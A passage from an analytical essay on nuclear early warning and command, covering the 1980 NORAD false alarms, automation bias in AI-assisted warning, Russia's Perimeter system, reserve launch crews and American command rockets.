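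The model and the alarm are the same in every row. The starting probability depends on a political judgment about the adversary's intentions, which no sensor can measure. Petrov made such a judgment in 1983 when he reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely. A government convinced that its enemy was about to strike could consider the same alarm almost conclusive.

The starting probability also depends on how often the model checks. A false alarm rate of one in 10,000 checks produces about one false alarm every 14 months if the model checks hourly, and about one a week if it checks every minute. An hourly attack probability of one in 1,000 is very high, because it adds up to about a 27 percent chance of attack over a 13-day crisis.

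Training can hide an assumption about how likely an attack is before any sensor readings arrive. If half the training examples are attacks, the model learns to start from a 50 percent chance. With the error rates above, it would then estimate a 99.99 percent chance of attack after an alarm. Engineers can correct the starting probability, but they have to choose its value, and an officer who sees only the final percentage won't know what they chose. If the model also takes in political news or troop movements, an officer who raises its estimate because of a crisis may count the same evidence twice.

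American records show that few missile warnings turned out to be serious. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences on missile warnings in the 18 months to June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America, or about seven conferences a day in total. Only four led to the next level, a Threat Assessment Conference, and none led to a Missile Attack Conference, which would have brought in the president.

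### The false alarms of June 1980

One of those four conferences took place on June 3, 1980, when a fault in NORAD's equipment sent false missile counts to other command centers. The Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command center and its alternate in Maryland each received data directly from the satellites and from radars watching for submarine-launched missiles, as well as NORAD's processed assessment of data from all the sensors. The fault affected only NORAD's assessment.

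The problem first appeared on May 28, when the Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate center's display briefly showed 9,000. Nobody raised the alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

At about 2:25 a.m. Eastern time on June 3, the Strategic Air Command's display went from showing two submarine-launched missiles to showing 200, and within about two minutes the duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to start their engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. The display cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board.

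Six minutes after the first false reading, the same display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles. The duty officer there called a conference, and the Pentagon's display soon showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already hit their targets. At 2:49 he raised it to a Threat Assessment Conference, which set off further precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The aircraft reserved for the president had taxied into position for an emergency launch but stayed on the ground. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading.

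NORAD then put its computers back into the same configuration to find the fault. On June 6 the error returned, even though technicians had installed a program to catch it. The Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the alternate center's showed 2,020. Bomber crews started their engines again. The conference ended within about four minutes, but the Strategic Air Command stayed on alert until 17 minutes after the first false reading.

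Investigators blamed the false missile alert on a 46-cent chip, although according to the National Security Archive, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests. In *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), a memorandum to Carter, Brown explained that NORAD's own screen had never shown the false attack because its data traveled by another route, so NORAD's officers couldn't see what their equipment was sending to everyone else. NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and later changed the message format and added a display of outgoing messages.

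Hart and Goldwater concluded that the human part of the system had worked. Officers gave them three reasons for disbelieving the screens: the sensors had detected nothing, the missile counts followed no logical pattern, and the command centers had received different numbers. Brown likewise told Carter that duty officers had known from the start that the alarm was probably false. *3/6 June False Indications*, a talking paper by NORAD staff, also states that no sensor detected anything.

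Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, is less impressed. He asks why the Pentagon raised the conference to a higher level if everybody knew the data were wrong. The senators said the duty officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous, since NORAD had already rejected the data several times. He also criticizes the second bomber alert, which came when people knew the system was producing errors. He acknowledges that starting the engines was reversible, and nobody came close to ordering a launch. But officers with direct evidence that no attack was under way still gave a lot of weight to random numbers on a screen.

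Podvig then asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system. Calling NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD's officers might not have known how the system reached its assessment. He concludes that a human in the loop guarantees little if that person is following a checklist designed around the assumption that an attack could come at any minute.

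He suggests that the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it may matter more than whether the technology is old-fashioned or AI. The officers' own reasons for doubt suggest that the technology matters more than he allows. The faulty chip produced nonsense that differed from place to place. A learned model could turn bad inputs into a plausible picture of an attack and send it to every command center, which would remove two of the officers' three reasons for doubt. The third, the lack of sensor detections, would remain, but officers would notice it only if they could still see the data directly from the sensors.

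### When officers only ratify the machine's finding

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. A person may act on a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Horowitz and colleagues cite flight-simulator experiments in which people using very good but imperfect automation made both kinds of mistake. Their military example is the Patriot air defense system, whose operators shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The operators had the final decision to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from the radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

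An officer's approval is useful only if the officer is more likely to approve true alarms than false ones. Suppose an officer approves 95 percent of alarms, whether they are true or false. The officer then blocks 5 percent of false alarms and 5 percent of real warnings, and an approved alarm is no more likely to be true than it was before approval. If an officer with the same formal role instead approves 90 percent of true alarms and 10 percent of false ones, approval multiplies the odds of a real attack by nine.

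In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested how far future officers rely on machine advice. In a survey experiment in May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Compared with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, the cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

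This is encouraging evidence that officers won't necessarily just accept what a machine tells them. However, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show that military training caused the difference. The task was also much easier than judging a nuclear warning. The cadets answered a voluntary survey that took a median of 12 minutes, and they did not face the possible destruction of their country.

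Making the model more accurate could worsen automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the invented example with hourly checks, an officer on duty for 1,000 hours a year would see a false alarm about once a decade. American officers in 1979 and 1980 dealt with possible threats about twice a week, so they had regular practice in dismissing them.

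The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that deserves trust. It could cause retaliation to fail if officers dismissed a correct report of an attack. Brown worried about this in 1980, telling Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause a real alarm to be ignored.

In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, and analysts disagree about which error this illustrates. Hays uses the case to warn that automation can leave people too little time to think, while Kahn and colleagues argue that the ship's combat system correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected its finding. The Navy's investigation found that the system had recorded the plane climbing while crew members reported it descending, so on that point at least, the crew would have done better to trust the system.

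### American, Russian and Chinese programs

The United States has announced plans for AI in nuclear command, but no public document shows that it has put a machine-learning model in charge of assessing an attack. General Anthony Cotton, as head of U.S. Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with people keeping authority over nuclear use. He also asked for more data scientists and described the adoption of AI in the nuclear systems as a gap still to be bridged. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the command had begun exploring such uses, but the United States had not explicitly decided to put AI at the critical decision points.

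According to Hays, developers are exploring AI for attack warning that combines sensor data and separates real threats from space debris or reflected sunlight. The U.S. Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile paths in cluttered data. Neither project is a fielded system that decides whether the country is under attack.

A broader plan would connect nuclear command to the networks used for conventional war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the armed forces. The strategy relies on AI to analyze incoming information, and one of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications. If this happens, AI built for conventional operations could affect what information nuclear commanders see, even if nobody installs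 a separate model for nuclear command.

Kahn and colleagues report that American forces made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, in the war against Iran. It delivered information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. This success is weak evidence that machine learning would work for nuclear warning, because conventional targeting gives a military many more real cases from which to learn and correct its mistakes.

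Evidence about Russia and China is much weaker. Hays argues that the United States must expect both to bring increasingly sophisticated AI into nuclear command, but this is a forecast. Khalin attributes an automatic strike capability to Russia's Kosvinsky facility, but that capability would not require machine learning. The sensor fusion research that Richter and Tom studied does not show what China's warning centers have installed.

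### More time and fewer errors

Supporters of AI in warning systems hope it will give leaders more time. If a model cut assessment time from five minutes to one, a leader facing a 30-minute missile flight would gain four minutes. This would matter most to a state planning to launch on warning. Perimeter's reserve crew would benefit less because it cannot act until weapons have exploded, though a quick assessment could still help it send an order before further strikes destroyed the command rockets.

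Leaders benefit from the extra minutes only if they use them to think or wait for more evidence, but a military could instead use them to plan for an earlier launch. Hays warns that faster processing may bypass the sensors needed to confirm a first report, and he recommends prioritizing resilience over speed. The case for AI is therefore stronger if the state still requires independent confirmation and does not shorten the time allowed for a decision.

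The risk of error depends on the model's role in the launch decision. If the model only adds one more condition for a launch, the direct danger is a failure to retaliate after a real attack. If its finding can replace proof of an explosion, a mistake could bypass Perimeter's main protection against false alarms. Even as an added condition, the model could lead officers to check the other evidence less carefully.

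Machine learning is more promising for monitoring equipment than for judging whether an attack has happened. Hays rates routine monitoring of sensors and communication links as low-risk, and automated threat assessment by opaque models as high-risk. Equipment also fails often enough to provide real training examples, while attacks are too rare to do so. In June 1980, NORAD sent out messages reporting missiles that no sensor had detected. A model monitoring those messages could have flagged the mismatch, but so could a fixed rule. After these false alarms, NORAD added programs that checked whether each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it.

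## Passing the decision to a surviving crew when leaders are silent

Even if a system assesses an attack accurately, someone must still decide how to respond. The country's leaders make that decision as long as the General Staff can reach them. Perimeter's reserve crew takes over only if contact is lost, under a rule that treats silence from the leadership as evidence that it has been destroyed.

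The decision passes to the crew when leaders are silent. If a fault makes living leaders appear silent, the crew can decide even though those leaders may already have decided otherwise.

### What counts as silence

Published accounts describe the test differently. In Podvig's 2025 paper, the reserve post must establish that both the national leadership and the General Staff's central command post have been lost. In the *Wired* article, the equipment checks for a working line to the General Staff's war room, while in the KPBS interview Thompson says it tries to reach the Defense Ministry. Viktor Surikov, whose team designed an automatic version, described a looser trigger. According to the interview record that Hines and colleagues published, his version would act if the leaders were "dead or unable to communicate", two cases that could not be told apart from inside a bunker.

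A check that tests only the communication line can be wrong about whether the leaders are alive. The war room's equipment might keep sending a routine signal after everyone in the room was dead, or a junior officer with no power to order retaliation might answer. The crew would then remain locked out, and retaliation would fail. The crew could also gain authority while the leaders were still alive in an aircraft or a second bunker with no connection to the reserve post. Requiring a particular official to identify himself at intervals would prevent the first error but make the second more common, because an official can miss a call for many harmless reasons.

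Designers must also decide how many channels have to fail before the crew gets its authority. Suppose the post has four channels, and a decapitation strike silences each with a probability of 90 percent. If all four must be silent, the crew gets its authority after only 66 percent of such strikes. If three are enough, the figure rises to 95 percent. Suppose also that each channel has a 5 percent chance of failing during a tense hour without an attack. Requiring only three silent channels then makes a false loss of contact about 77 times as likely as requiring all four. These figures assume that channels fail independently, which is as doubtful for communication lines as for sensors.

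No public account gives a minimum length for the silence. In the *Wired* version, authority passes to the crew as soon as the equipment detects that the lines are dead. A delay would keep short faults from triggering the transfer. If harmless interruptions lasted five minutes on average and ended at random, about 14 percent would outlast a ten-minute wait and 2 percent a twenty-minute wait. But if the post and its rockets had a 2 percent chance of being destroyed in each minute of an attack, they would have only about a two-thirds chance of surviving twenty minutes. A delay also offers little protection against a cut cable or a jammer, since an enemy can keep either in place for hours.

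British missile submarines can use a slower test because they are hard to find. A captain who has lost contact with his superiors is supposed to look for several signs that Britain still exists, reportedly including whether BBC Radio 4 is on the air. He waits until after these checks to open a sealed letter containing the prime minister's instructions. The crew of a bunker whose location the enemy probably knows has much less time for such checks.

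### Why silence is weak evidence

On the night of November 24, 1961, the Strategic Air Command lost all its links to NORAD and the early-warning radars at once. The command had several routes for these messages, so its officers had to decide whether the cause was an enemy attack or an improbable coincidence. They alerted their bases, and bomber crews started their engines. A B-52 flying near Thule contacted the radar station by radio and reported that no attack had taken place. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the supposedly separate lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

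The officers had good reason to be alarmed because they believed the lines followed independent routes, which made total silence seem almost impossible without an attack. They recovered because an aircraft happened to be in position to check the radar station by a different route. A reserve crew under a mountain might not have an aircraft it could call.

Equipment faults have also cut crews off from their missiles. In October 2010, American officers in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 long-range missiles for nearly an hour, apparently because of a badly seated circuit card. Nobody mistook the fault for an attack, but the country was at peace and the officers could telephone their headquarters.

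In a crisis, silence has more possible causes, and several are deliberate. Armies in conventional wars jam radios, break into computer networks, and bomb headquarters and relay stations. Some of the satellites, cables and command posts that conventional forces use may also serve nuclear forces, so an attacker who wanted only to disrupt an army's communications might unknowingly cut off the nuclear reserve post. Leaders who were still alive might respond with nuclear weapons, which the doctrine described in *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* allows, or they might hold back. Without contact, the crew would not know what they had decided.

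The value of silence as evidence depends on how often it occurs when the leaders are alive. Let S be silence on every channel and D the destruction of the leadership. Then

P(D | S) = P(S | D)P(D) / [P(S | D)P(D) + P(S | not D)P(not D)].

Suppose silence follows 90 percent of decapitation strikes, and the chance of such a strike in a given hour of a crisis is one in 1,000. If harmless faults silence every channel in only one hour out of 100,000, there is about a 99 percent chance that silence means the leaders are dead. If jamming and sabotage raise the rate of false silence to one hour in 200, that chance falls to about 15 percent. Engineers who measured the rate of false silence in peacetime would be overconfident in the system when it was most likely to be armed.

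Requiring nuclear explosions prevents a launch on silence alone, but the two conditions are not independent. A single weapon could destroy a communications hub but spare the leaders. A nuclear explosion high above the country could disrupt radio links over a wide area and might also trigger the detonation sensors. In either case, one event would meet both conditions that remain after arming.

False silence, when leaders are alive but cannot reach the crew, is especially dangerous after a small attack or an accident. If leaders decided not to retaliate for a single explosion, an order to hold back would need a working communication line, just as a launch order would. If the lines had failed, the crew could not tell whether the leaders had chosen restraint or been killed. A launch against the leaders' decision would be a mistake even though every sensor had worked correctly.

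### What the reserve crew knows and can do

A Soviet launch order normally passed through the command posts of the Strategic Rocket Forces, its missile armies and their divisions. Perimeter skips these levels and passes authority straight to the reserve post. The intermediate headquarters would be early targets in an attack, so a system that needed every level to survive would be easy to break. But each level also gives someone a chance to notice an error, and skipping them leaves the decision to the people in one room.

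According to a description on the website Daily Kos (2009), three or four duty officers work in a concrete globe deep underground outside Moscow. The account is secondhand, but its three-item checklist for the officers matches the conditions that Podvig describes.

Sources disagree about the crew's seniority. On the radio, Thompson described "some junior official in a bunker", while Yarynich says someone with the rank of deputy minister would be in charge. Both could be right if a senior official took over the post during a crisis. A deputy minister would know more about the politics of the war and might feel entitled to use his own judgment, but he would have to reach the post before the attack. In a surprise attack, whoever was already on duty would decide.

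The crew would know from the three conditions that the leaders had considered an attack possible, that nuclear weapons had apparently exploded, and that nobody was answering. It would not know who had attacked, and it might not know whether the explosions came from a full attack, a limited one or an accident. The leaders might have ordered retaliation just before they died, in which case missiles or submarines could already be carrying it out.

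The crew also could not know whether the war was about to end. A surviving leader in an aircraft might be negotiating a ceasefire with the enemy while out of contact with his own reserve post, and a launch by the crew would destroy the ceasefire. The preliminary authorization would not help, because the leaders would have given it before the negotiations began, possibly when they knew only that a radar had raised an alarm.

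According to published accounts, the crew can send the launch order, withhold it, or wait and try to restore contact. Nothing in them suggests that it can plan a smaller strike or choose a different enemy. Leaders with the same information could also order a limited response or ask the other side what had happened.

### Comparison with American pre-delegation

The United States tried to solve the same problem through ordinary pre-delegation, in which a leader authorizes senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if no order can reach them in time. President Eisenhower approved such an authorization in 1957, and in 1959 his administration completed detailed instructions for emergencies that left no time for a decision by the president or a legal successor. The Strategic Air Command kept a command aircraft, code-named Looking Glass, in the air around the clock from 1961 to 1990. A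 general on board could take command of the force if an attack destroyed the headquarters on the ground.

Both countries wanted someone to be able to retaliate after a decapitation strike, but they controlled that person differently. An American commander had to judge for himself whether he had lost contact and whether the situation fitted his instructions. He had a staff, other sources of information and wide military responsibilities. Perimeter's equipment first checks whether the conditions for launch have been met, and it blocks the reserve crew's controls until they have. The crew therefore has less opportunity than an American commander had to act without authority, but also less information for recognizing an error by the equipment.

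Giving authority to many people makes it more likely that one survives. If ten commanders each had an independent 30 percent chance of surviving, at least one would survive 97 percent of the time. But if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly launching in a crisis, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 1 percent. A single reserve crew with an 80 percent chance of survival would be less likely to be available, but if it was as reliable as each commander, the risk of a wrongful launch would be a tenth as high. A state can justify relying on one crew only if it can protect that crew's post very well.

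The survivors' instructions can be as dangerous as the choice of who receives them. According to notes of a White House meeting in October 1968, American instructions code-named "Furtherance" called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing in an attack, even a conventional or accidental one. President Johnson approved changes that allowed a limited response and ruled out answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

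Those changes addressed the problem a reserve crew would face in its bunker. Instructions written before an attack can't identify the attacker or its purpose, so they should allow more than one response. But choosing among responses requires information, and a few officers cut off from the outside world would have less of it than an American regional commander.

### Whether Perimeter could launch without its crew

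All this assumes that the crew makes the decision. People who described Perimeter after the Cold War disagreed about whether it could launch without the crew.

| Person | Position | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomey Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces | Once somebody activated it in a crisis, the system would launch everything automatically |
| Vitaly Katayev | Central Committee adviser on the arms industry | Leaders would lift a block, after which sensors could launch a command rocket; it was working by the early 1980s |
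| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of a missile research institute, 1976–1992 | His team designed an automatic trigger, but the military leadership rejected it |
| Valery Yarynich | Former colonel who worked on command systems | The system has no capability to send the order without the crew |
| Bruce Blair | American scholar and former missile launch officer | Automatic, in his 1993 account; semi-automatic by 2007 |
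| David Hoffman | American journalist and historian | Soviet officials considered full automation but kept people in the bunker |
| Pavel Podvig | Specialist who studied Soviet documents | Officials discussed an automatic mode but never used it; the crew's freedom to decide is unknown |

Surikov was closest to the design. In September 1993 he told Hines that he and his subordinates had designed sensors for ground shock, light and radiation to trigger the command rockets. He briefed his institute's director, Yuri Mozzhorin, and Oleg Baklanov, whom he described as the Central Committee secretary for military industry. Both approved. Marshal Akhromeyev then rejected the design on Korobushin's recommendation, and the trigger "was never realized".

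This account is credible partly because a designer who wanted to exaggerate his importance would have had little reason to say that the armed forces turned down his invention. The dates are less clear. Hines inferred that the rejection came after September 6, 1984, when Akhromeyev became chief of the General Staff. But Baklanov became a Central Committee secretary only in 1988, after several years as the minister responsible for missile production. Either Surikov used a title that Baklanov acquired later, or the idea was still under consideration three years after Perimeter entered service.

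Surikov was less reliable on general strategy, or at least disagreed with other evidence. He told Hines that the basic Soviet plan was to strike first, because well-informed leaders did not believe their missiles and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively. Podvig concludes from other sources that the Soviet Union planned to retaliate. Surikov could still have known exactly what happened to his own design, but his testimony does not establish whether another team later built something similar.

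Korobushin's claim of an automatic system is hard to dismiss because he was well placed to know what the Rocket Forces operated. It is also the hardest claim to reconcile with Surikov's account, because Surikov named Korobushin as the officer who had persuaded Akhromeyev to reject automation. Korobushin may have been describing the design he opposed, or the automatic flight of the rockets after somebody had ordered their launch. Or Surikov may have been wrong about Korobushin's role. The two accounts are not fully independent, because Korobushin had told Hines about the system months before Hines asked Surikov about "Dead Hand" by name.

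Katayev worked in the Central Committee department that dealt with the arms industry. He would have seen proposals, test reports and disputes between ministries, but he was less likely to know what officers in a command post could do. His claim that the automatic system was working by the early 1980s also conflicts with the 1985 document in which Oleg Belyakov, the head of Katayev's department, was still pressing for one.

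The interviews have limits. Hines and colleagues explain that some participants disliked tape recorders and that the researchers sometimes had to prompt participants with provocative remarks. The record of Surikov's interview comes from notes. In his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), Hines thanks Katayev and Surikov for arranging several important interviews and helping him map the Soviet decision structure. He used that map to weigh the testimony, so two of the witnesses influenced how he judged the others.

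Hines relied even more on General Andrian Danilevich, whose fellow generals considered him perhaps the most credible authority on the General Staff's strategic thinking. Danilevich was well placed to explain why the staff would want a reserve command system. Hines concludes from all the interviews that Soviet officers preferred to strike first but were deeply pessimistic about managing it, so they also prepared extensively to retaliate. That explains why they needed a surviving command post, but not whether a person or an automatic system sent the order from it.

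Yarynich gave the clearest denial. He told Thompson (2009) that Soviet engineers designed several fully automatic systems before 1985 and that the high command rejected them all. He said the people in the bunker of the finished system can launch if there are explosions and all communications are broken, and he stressed the word "can". Yarynich was not a neutral witness, because he had helped build Perimeter and wanted others to see it as a safeguard. But he and Surikov, who approached the subject from different positions, agree that the high command rejected full automation.

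Hoffman and Blair add less independent evidence. Hoffman drew on Yarynich and on Katayev's papers. Blair knew from experience how American launch crews worked, but for the Soviet system he depended on what Russians told him. He first described the system as "automatic" and later as "semi-automatic", which suggests that better information moved him towards Yarynich's account.

Podvig is a later researcher who did not witness the debate, but his conclusion has the advantage of resting partly on documents written while officials were arguing about the system, rather than on later memories. The documents show that Belyakov's proposal lacked enough support among the leaders.

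The evidence best supports the conclusion that engineers designed an automatic trigger but the military leadership did not adopt it. Accounts still differ on what the equipment could do. Yarynich said that the order could not go out without the crew, while Podvig wrote in 2026 that the technical capability for an automatic strike existed in the 1980s. In practical terms, they may both be right. If the circuit is complete except for a switch that an officer must turn, the system can't launch by itself but would be easy to modify so that it could.

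Even if a person always turns the switch, that person may have nothing to decide. A crew ordered to launch whenever three conditions are met would make no assessment of its own, even though the system would not be automatic. Podvig therefore goes slightly too far in inferring, from the fact that the automatic mode was never used, that somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the overall situation. Podvig also states that the crew's autonomy is unknown, which is the safer claim.

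### Whether the crew is a real check

The best Soviet evidence that officers question strange orders is a mistaken alert order from the mid-1970s. It apparently reached every level of the Strategic Rocket Forces, from the central command post down to the divisions, but only one of about thirty centers complied.

The episode does not show that a reserve crew would refuse a mistaken launch order 29 times out of 30. The order came in peacetime, when nothing else suggested an attack, and the centers could communicate with each other. It also only called for raising readiness, so ignoring it briefly was unlikely to lose a war. The episode also raises a concern for deterrence, because some officers who are used to dismissing unexpected orders might dismiss a genuine one.

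Every indicator in front of the reserve crew would point to an attack, and nobody outside could contradict them. Thompson raises this objection to Yarynich's confidence in the crew. He agrees that an officer could decide not to press the button, but points out that the officer would be a soldier alone in a bunker, surrounded by evidence that the enemy has just destroyed his country and everyone he knows.

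The crew of a Soviet submarine faced a milder version of this situation during the Cuban missile crisis. On October 27, 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the submarine B-59 to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow for some time. Vadim Orlov, a communications officer on board, recalled that the exhausted captain thought war might already have started and ordered the torpedo made ready. Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, helped calm him. Other Soviet officers have questioned parts of Orlov's story.

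Orlov's account, if accurate, supports both sides. Isolation and violence brought a trained captain close to using a nuclear weapon when no nuclear war had begun, but Arkhipov, under the same conditions, remained unconvinced. He was senior enough to argue with the captain, and he was aboard that submarine largely by chance. A reserve crew might not include anyone with the standing and temperament to object.

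Militaries also select and train crews to carry out launch orders. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, training as an American missile launch officer, asked how he could know that an order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. Such selection makes sense if the main danger is a crew that refuses a valid order, but it also removes some of the people most likely to question a mistaken one.

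Practice may have a similar effect. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), a Soviet general recalls a 1972 command exercise in which General Secretary Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. When asked to push a button, Brezhnev trembled and checked with his defense minister that it was "definitely an exercise". A crew that rehearsed the procedure every month would probably not react like that. Rehearsal makes officers faster and less prone to technical errors, but it may also teach them to treat the conditions as a cue to act.

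Adding officers to a bunker makes a mistaken launch less likely only if each of them can stop it. Suppose that each of three officers has an independent 10 percent chance of objecting to a mistaken launch. If all three must agree, the crew blocks 27 percent of such launches. If any one of them can launch alone, the crew blocks only 0.1 percent. In practice their judgments would not be independent, because they would see the same displays, share the same training and hear each other's opinions. The automation bias discussed earlier would also push them in the same direction.

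### Freedom to refuse

A government that gives the crew real freedom to refuse to launch makes retaliation less certain. If it trains or orders the crew never to refuse, the crew adds no protection against a mistaken launch, except perhaps when the equipment has obviously malfunctioned.

The crew helps to distinguish real attacks from errors only if it is more likely to launch when a real attack has met the conditions than when an error has. If it sees the same three indicators in both cases, it has no basis for treating them differently and will be equally likely to launch in each. A crew that refuses 30 percent of the time would then prevent 30 percent of mistaken launches but also fail to answer 30 percent of real attacks.

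Whether that loss of certainty is acceptable depends partly on what deters an enemy. An attacker that expects to lose its largest cities has little to gain from an attack, even if the chance of retaliation is 70 percent rather than 100, so the loss may weaken deterrence only slightly. But supporters of automation worried about an enemy willing to gamble that killing the leaders would prevent retaliation, and such an enemy might see a hesitant crew as one more reason to try.

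Some officers might refuse to launch because they doubt that the attack was real, that the leaders are dead, or that the leaders would have wanted to respond. Refusals of this kind can prevent mistaken launches. Other officers might believe all the evidence and still refuse, because retaliation could no longer protect anyone and would kill millions of people. The threat was meant to prevent the attack, and carrying it out afterward can't achieve that purpose, though the state would still see the refusal as a failed retaliation. Better sensors would not change these officers' minds, because they already accept the facts.

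British prime ministers deal with part of this problem by recording their decision in the sealed letter. They can reportedly order a submarine captain to retaliate, order him not to, or let him use his own judgment. A captain ordered to retaliate could still wait and look for more evidence if he doubted that Britain had been destroyed, but he would not have to guess what the prime minister wanted. Soviet leaders could have left the reserve crew similar instructions for a single explosion or an attack by an unidentified enemy, but no public evidence shows whether they did.

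Instructions would help only if the crew could recognize which case it was in. To make a greater than b, designers would have to give the crew information beyond the three conditions. A receiver for civilian and foreign broadcasts might reveal that Moscow was intact or that governments were negotiating. A separate line to a distant city would let the officers ask somebody what had happened, as the B-52 crew did at Thule in 1961. An enemy could send false reassurance over these channels, so the crew would need some way to judge what it heard, and every minute spent judging would reduce the chance that its own order got out.

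## Relaying the launch order automatically to the surviving forces

After the reserve crew decides to launch, its order still has to reach missiles thousands of kilometers apart through a network damaged by the attack. Machines can relay the order to them. How this affects the risks of mistaken launch and failed retaliation depends on whether a person or a machine receives the order.

### Relay to crews and relay to missiles

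An automatic relay can send the launch order to a crew, who check it and carry out the launch procedure, or directly to equipment on the launcher, which then fires the missile with nobody on site. Only the relay to a crew keeps a last human step, because the crew can still refuse or notice that something is wrong. The two designs are easy to confuse because one radio broadcast can serve both.

Russia apparently has two ways to carry out a launch order. According to FAS, the General Staff can send unlock and launch codes to weapon crews, who then launch, or it can launch land-based missiles remotely from command centers near Moscow and elsewhere, bypassing the intermediate headquarters and the launch crews. FAS also claims that the General Staff could start an attack without political permission because it has direct access to the codes. That conflicts with Podvig's account, in which the equipment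 cannot carry out a launch order until the leaders have given preliminary authorization.

Somebody still has to send the order in a relay to missiles, unless the decision is automated too. What changes is how many people can stop a launch afterward. The mistaken alert order of the mid-1970s, which only about one Soviet center in thirty obeyed, gives a rough idea of what those people add. Suppose 30 crews receive a mistaken launch order, and each has an independent one-in-thirty chance of obeying it. The chance that at least one crew launches is

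1 − (29/30)³⁰ ≈ 64%.

Crews who act separately are much better at reducing the size of a mistaken launch than at preventing one. On average, one crew would launch instead of 30, but the other country would still have suffered a nuclear attack and would probably retaliate.

Crews that are unable or unwilling to launch reduce the size of the retaliation. If 80 percent of the surviving missiles had a crew able and willing to launch, relaying the order directly to the missiles would increase the response by a quarter. The gain would be larger if an attack killed crews more easily than it destroyed missiles.

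### How Perimeter's command rockets pass on the order

According to Yarynich's 2003 book, Perimeter sends the order from a radio command center to command rockets, which broadcast it in flight. Command posts at every level and receivers on the launchers can pick up the broadcast, so the system relays the order to both crews and missiles.

The human role in carrying out the order depends on the weapon. Officers normally control uncrewed missile silos from a separate command post, but if those officers are dead, a silo's own receiver can accept the order. Mobile launchers have crews, but the flight mission (the data that guide the missile to its target) loads automatically, so the crew does not choose the target.

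Submerged submarines cannot receive the broadcast directly because ordinary radio waves barely penetrate seawater. Ground stations have to pick up the order and resend it at very low frequencies, which reach deeper. This relay depends on large fixed antennas that may not survive. Even when the relay is automatic, the submarine's crew still has to act on the order.

A rocket makes a good transmitter because of its height. A transmitter at height h can reach receivers in its line of sight out to a distance along the ground of about

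d = R · arccos(R / (R + h)),

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometers, and the arccosine is in radians. A 100-meter mast reaches about 36 kilometers. A rocket at 1,100 kilometers, roughly the height of the American equivalent, reaches about 3,500 kilometers in every direction. The Soviet Union was about 10,000 kilometers across, so one rocket at that height could not have covered the whole country at once, but it would have covered more as it flew.

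Yarynich estimates that the order takes 35 to 40 minutes to reach the most distant missiles. The November 1984 exercise fits this estimate, since 40 minutes passed between its two missile launches, but its planners could have chosen any interval.

If the attack is still going on, such a delay means more launchers are destroyed before they can fire. If, for illustration, each waiting launcher had a 2 percent chance of being destroyed every minute, only about 45 percent would remain after 40 minutes. Yarynich concludes that Perimeter makes retaliation likely but that the retaliation might be small. Because he helped build the system, this modest claim is more credible than what he says about its calming effect.

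### The American Emergency Rocket Communications System

The United States had command rockets two decades before Perimeter entered service. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran American bombers and land-based missiles, asked for them in September 1961, and the first successful test followed on May 31, 1962. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS)* (1998), SAC declared an interim version operational on July 11, 1963, at Wisner, West Point and Tekamah in Nebraska.

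The interim version used small Blue Scout Junior rockets on trailers. Crews could move the rockets but had to launch them in the open, where a nearby explosion could easily have destroyed them. SAC therefore moved the transmitters to Minuteman II missiles in hardened silos at Whiteman Air Force Base, Missouri. The first went into service there on October 10, 1967, and the Nebraska sites closed that December.

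Official accounts differ on the number of missiles. Hill Air Force Base's *ERCS System* gives ten from 1967, while the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Emergency Rocket Communications System* gives six at first and up to 12 by the mid-1980s. The War Zone's *This ICBM-Launched Satellite Could Transmit Nuclear Codes* cites Air Force data showing eight to ten on alert in any year from 1980 to 1990, and reports that the Air Force removed the last ten in 1991. Hill's figure may be the final count.

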